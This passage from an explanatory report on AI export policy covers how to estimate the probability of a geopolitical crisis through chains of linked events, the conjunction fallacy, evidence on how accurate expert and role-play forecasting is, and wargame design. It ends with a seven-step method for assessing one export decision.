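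Other routes to a crisis raise the total. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the refused country's weaker cyber defences lead to one, and an 8% chance that Beijing treats the refusal as a step towards encirclement and a crisis follows. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (0.904 × 0.95 × 0.92) ≈ 21%

The routes may share causes, such as hostility in Beijing, so the true total could be lower, though not below the 9.6% for the original chain.

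Small errors in the link estimates also add up. If every estimate is ten points too high, the correct figure for the chain is about 4%. If every estimate is ten points too low, it is about 19%. Errors in the same direction are likely when one person estimates all the links, because that person's view of Beijing's intentions affects several of them.

Another common mistake is to estimate a link's probability without assuming that the earlier links have happened. Military concessions seldom cause crises, so an analyst might give the last link 5%. But a concession won through AI dependence might alarm Washington far more than an ordinary one. Using 5% instead of 40% would cut the result to 1.2%.

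Added detail can also make a scenario seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

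### How accurate are these methods?

Some evidence supports role-playing as a method for predicting conflicts. Kesten Green (2002) described six real conflicts to different groups and asked them to predict the outcomes. People who acted out the parties' roles were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. However, a small dispute with a few possible outcomes is much easier to simulate than years of rivalry between nuclear powers.

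Experts often forecast poorly on their own. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from nearly 300 specialists over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average they barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. In later tournaments, training, teamwork and regular scoring improved forecasts, mostly on questions that could be settled within about a year. Forecasters get no such feedback on questions such as whether chip sales will make a war more likely in the 2030s.

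Games about AI rivalry have no comparable record because few of the events they depict have happened. In the Federation of American Scientists discussion, several participants noted that expert forecasts of the time until AGI had shortened. A scenario's sequence of events may therefore be more useful than its dates.

Wargames would be more useful if they were better designed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, distinguishes teaching games from analytic games, which control the variables and are run often enough to test a hypothesis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames closer to the analytic kind, which gave experienced players different information. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that results depend on the quality of the players, that the best players are often unavailable, and that readers may not know who paid for a game.

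### Assessing one export decision

An official deciding whether to supply the country in the example could proceed as follows:

1. List the realistic options, such as hosted access, access for selected agencies, published weights and refusal. Estimate the risk of each one, including refusal.
2. For each important task, find the best substitute and estimate how soon the country could use it.
3. Write out several routes from each option, including some that reduce the danger. Supplying the country might keep it out of Beijing's debt, for example, but might also alarm Beijing.
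4. Ask several people to estimate each link separately before they discuss it, and to give a range. Include someone who knows the importing government.
5. Compare the options using the whole range of estimates. If hosted access looks safer than refusal only when one doubtful link is above 70%, the decision depends on that link.
6. Run a game about that link and change one thing between groups, such as whether a good Chinese substitute exists. Let the players choose options that the designers didn't expect.
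7. Record the estimates and the events that would change them. Commey treats national policy as an input to the speed at which groups find substitutes, and recommends reviewing a release when controls, rival models or deployment costs change. With the best open models changing every few months, the review may be due before the contract is signed.
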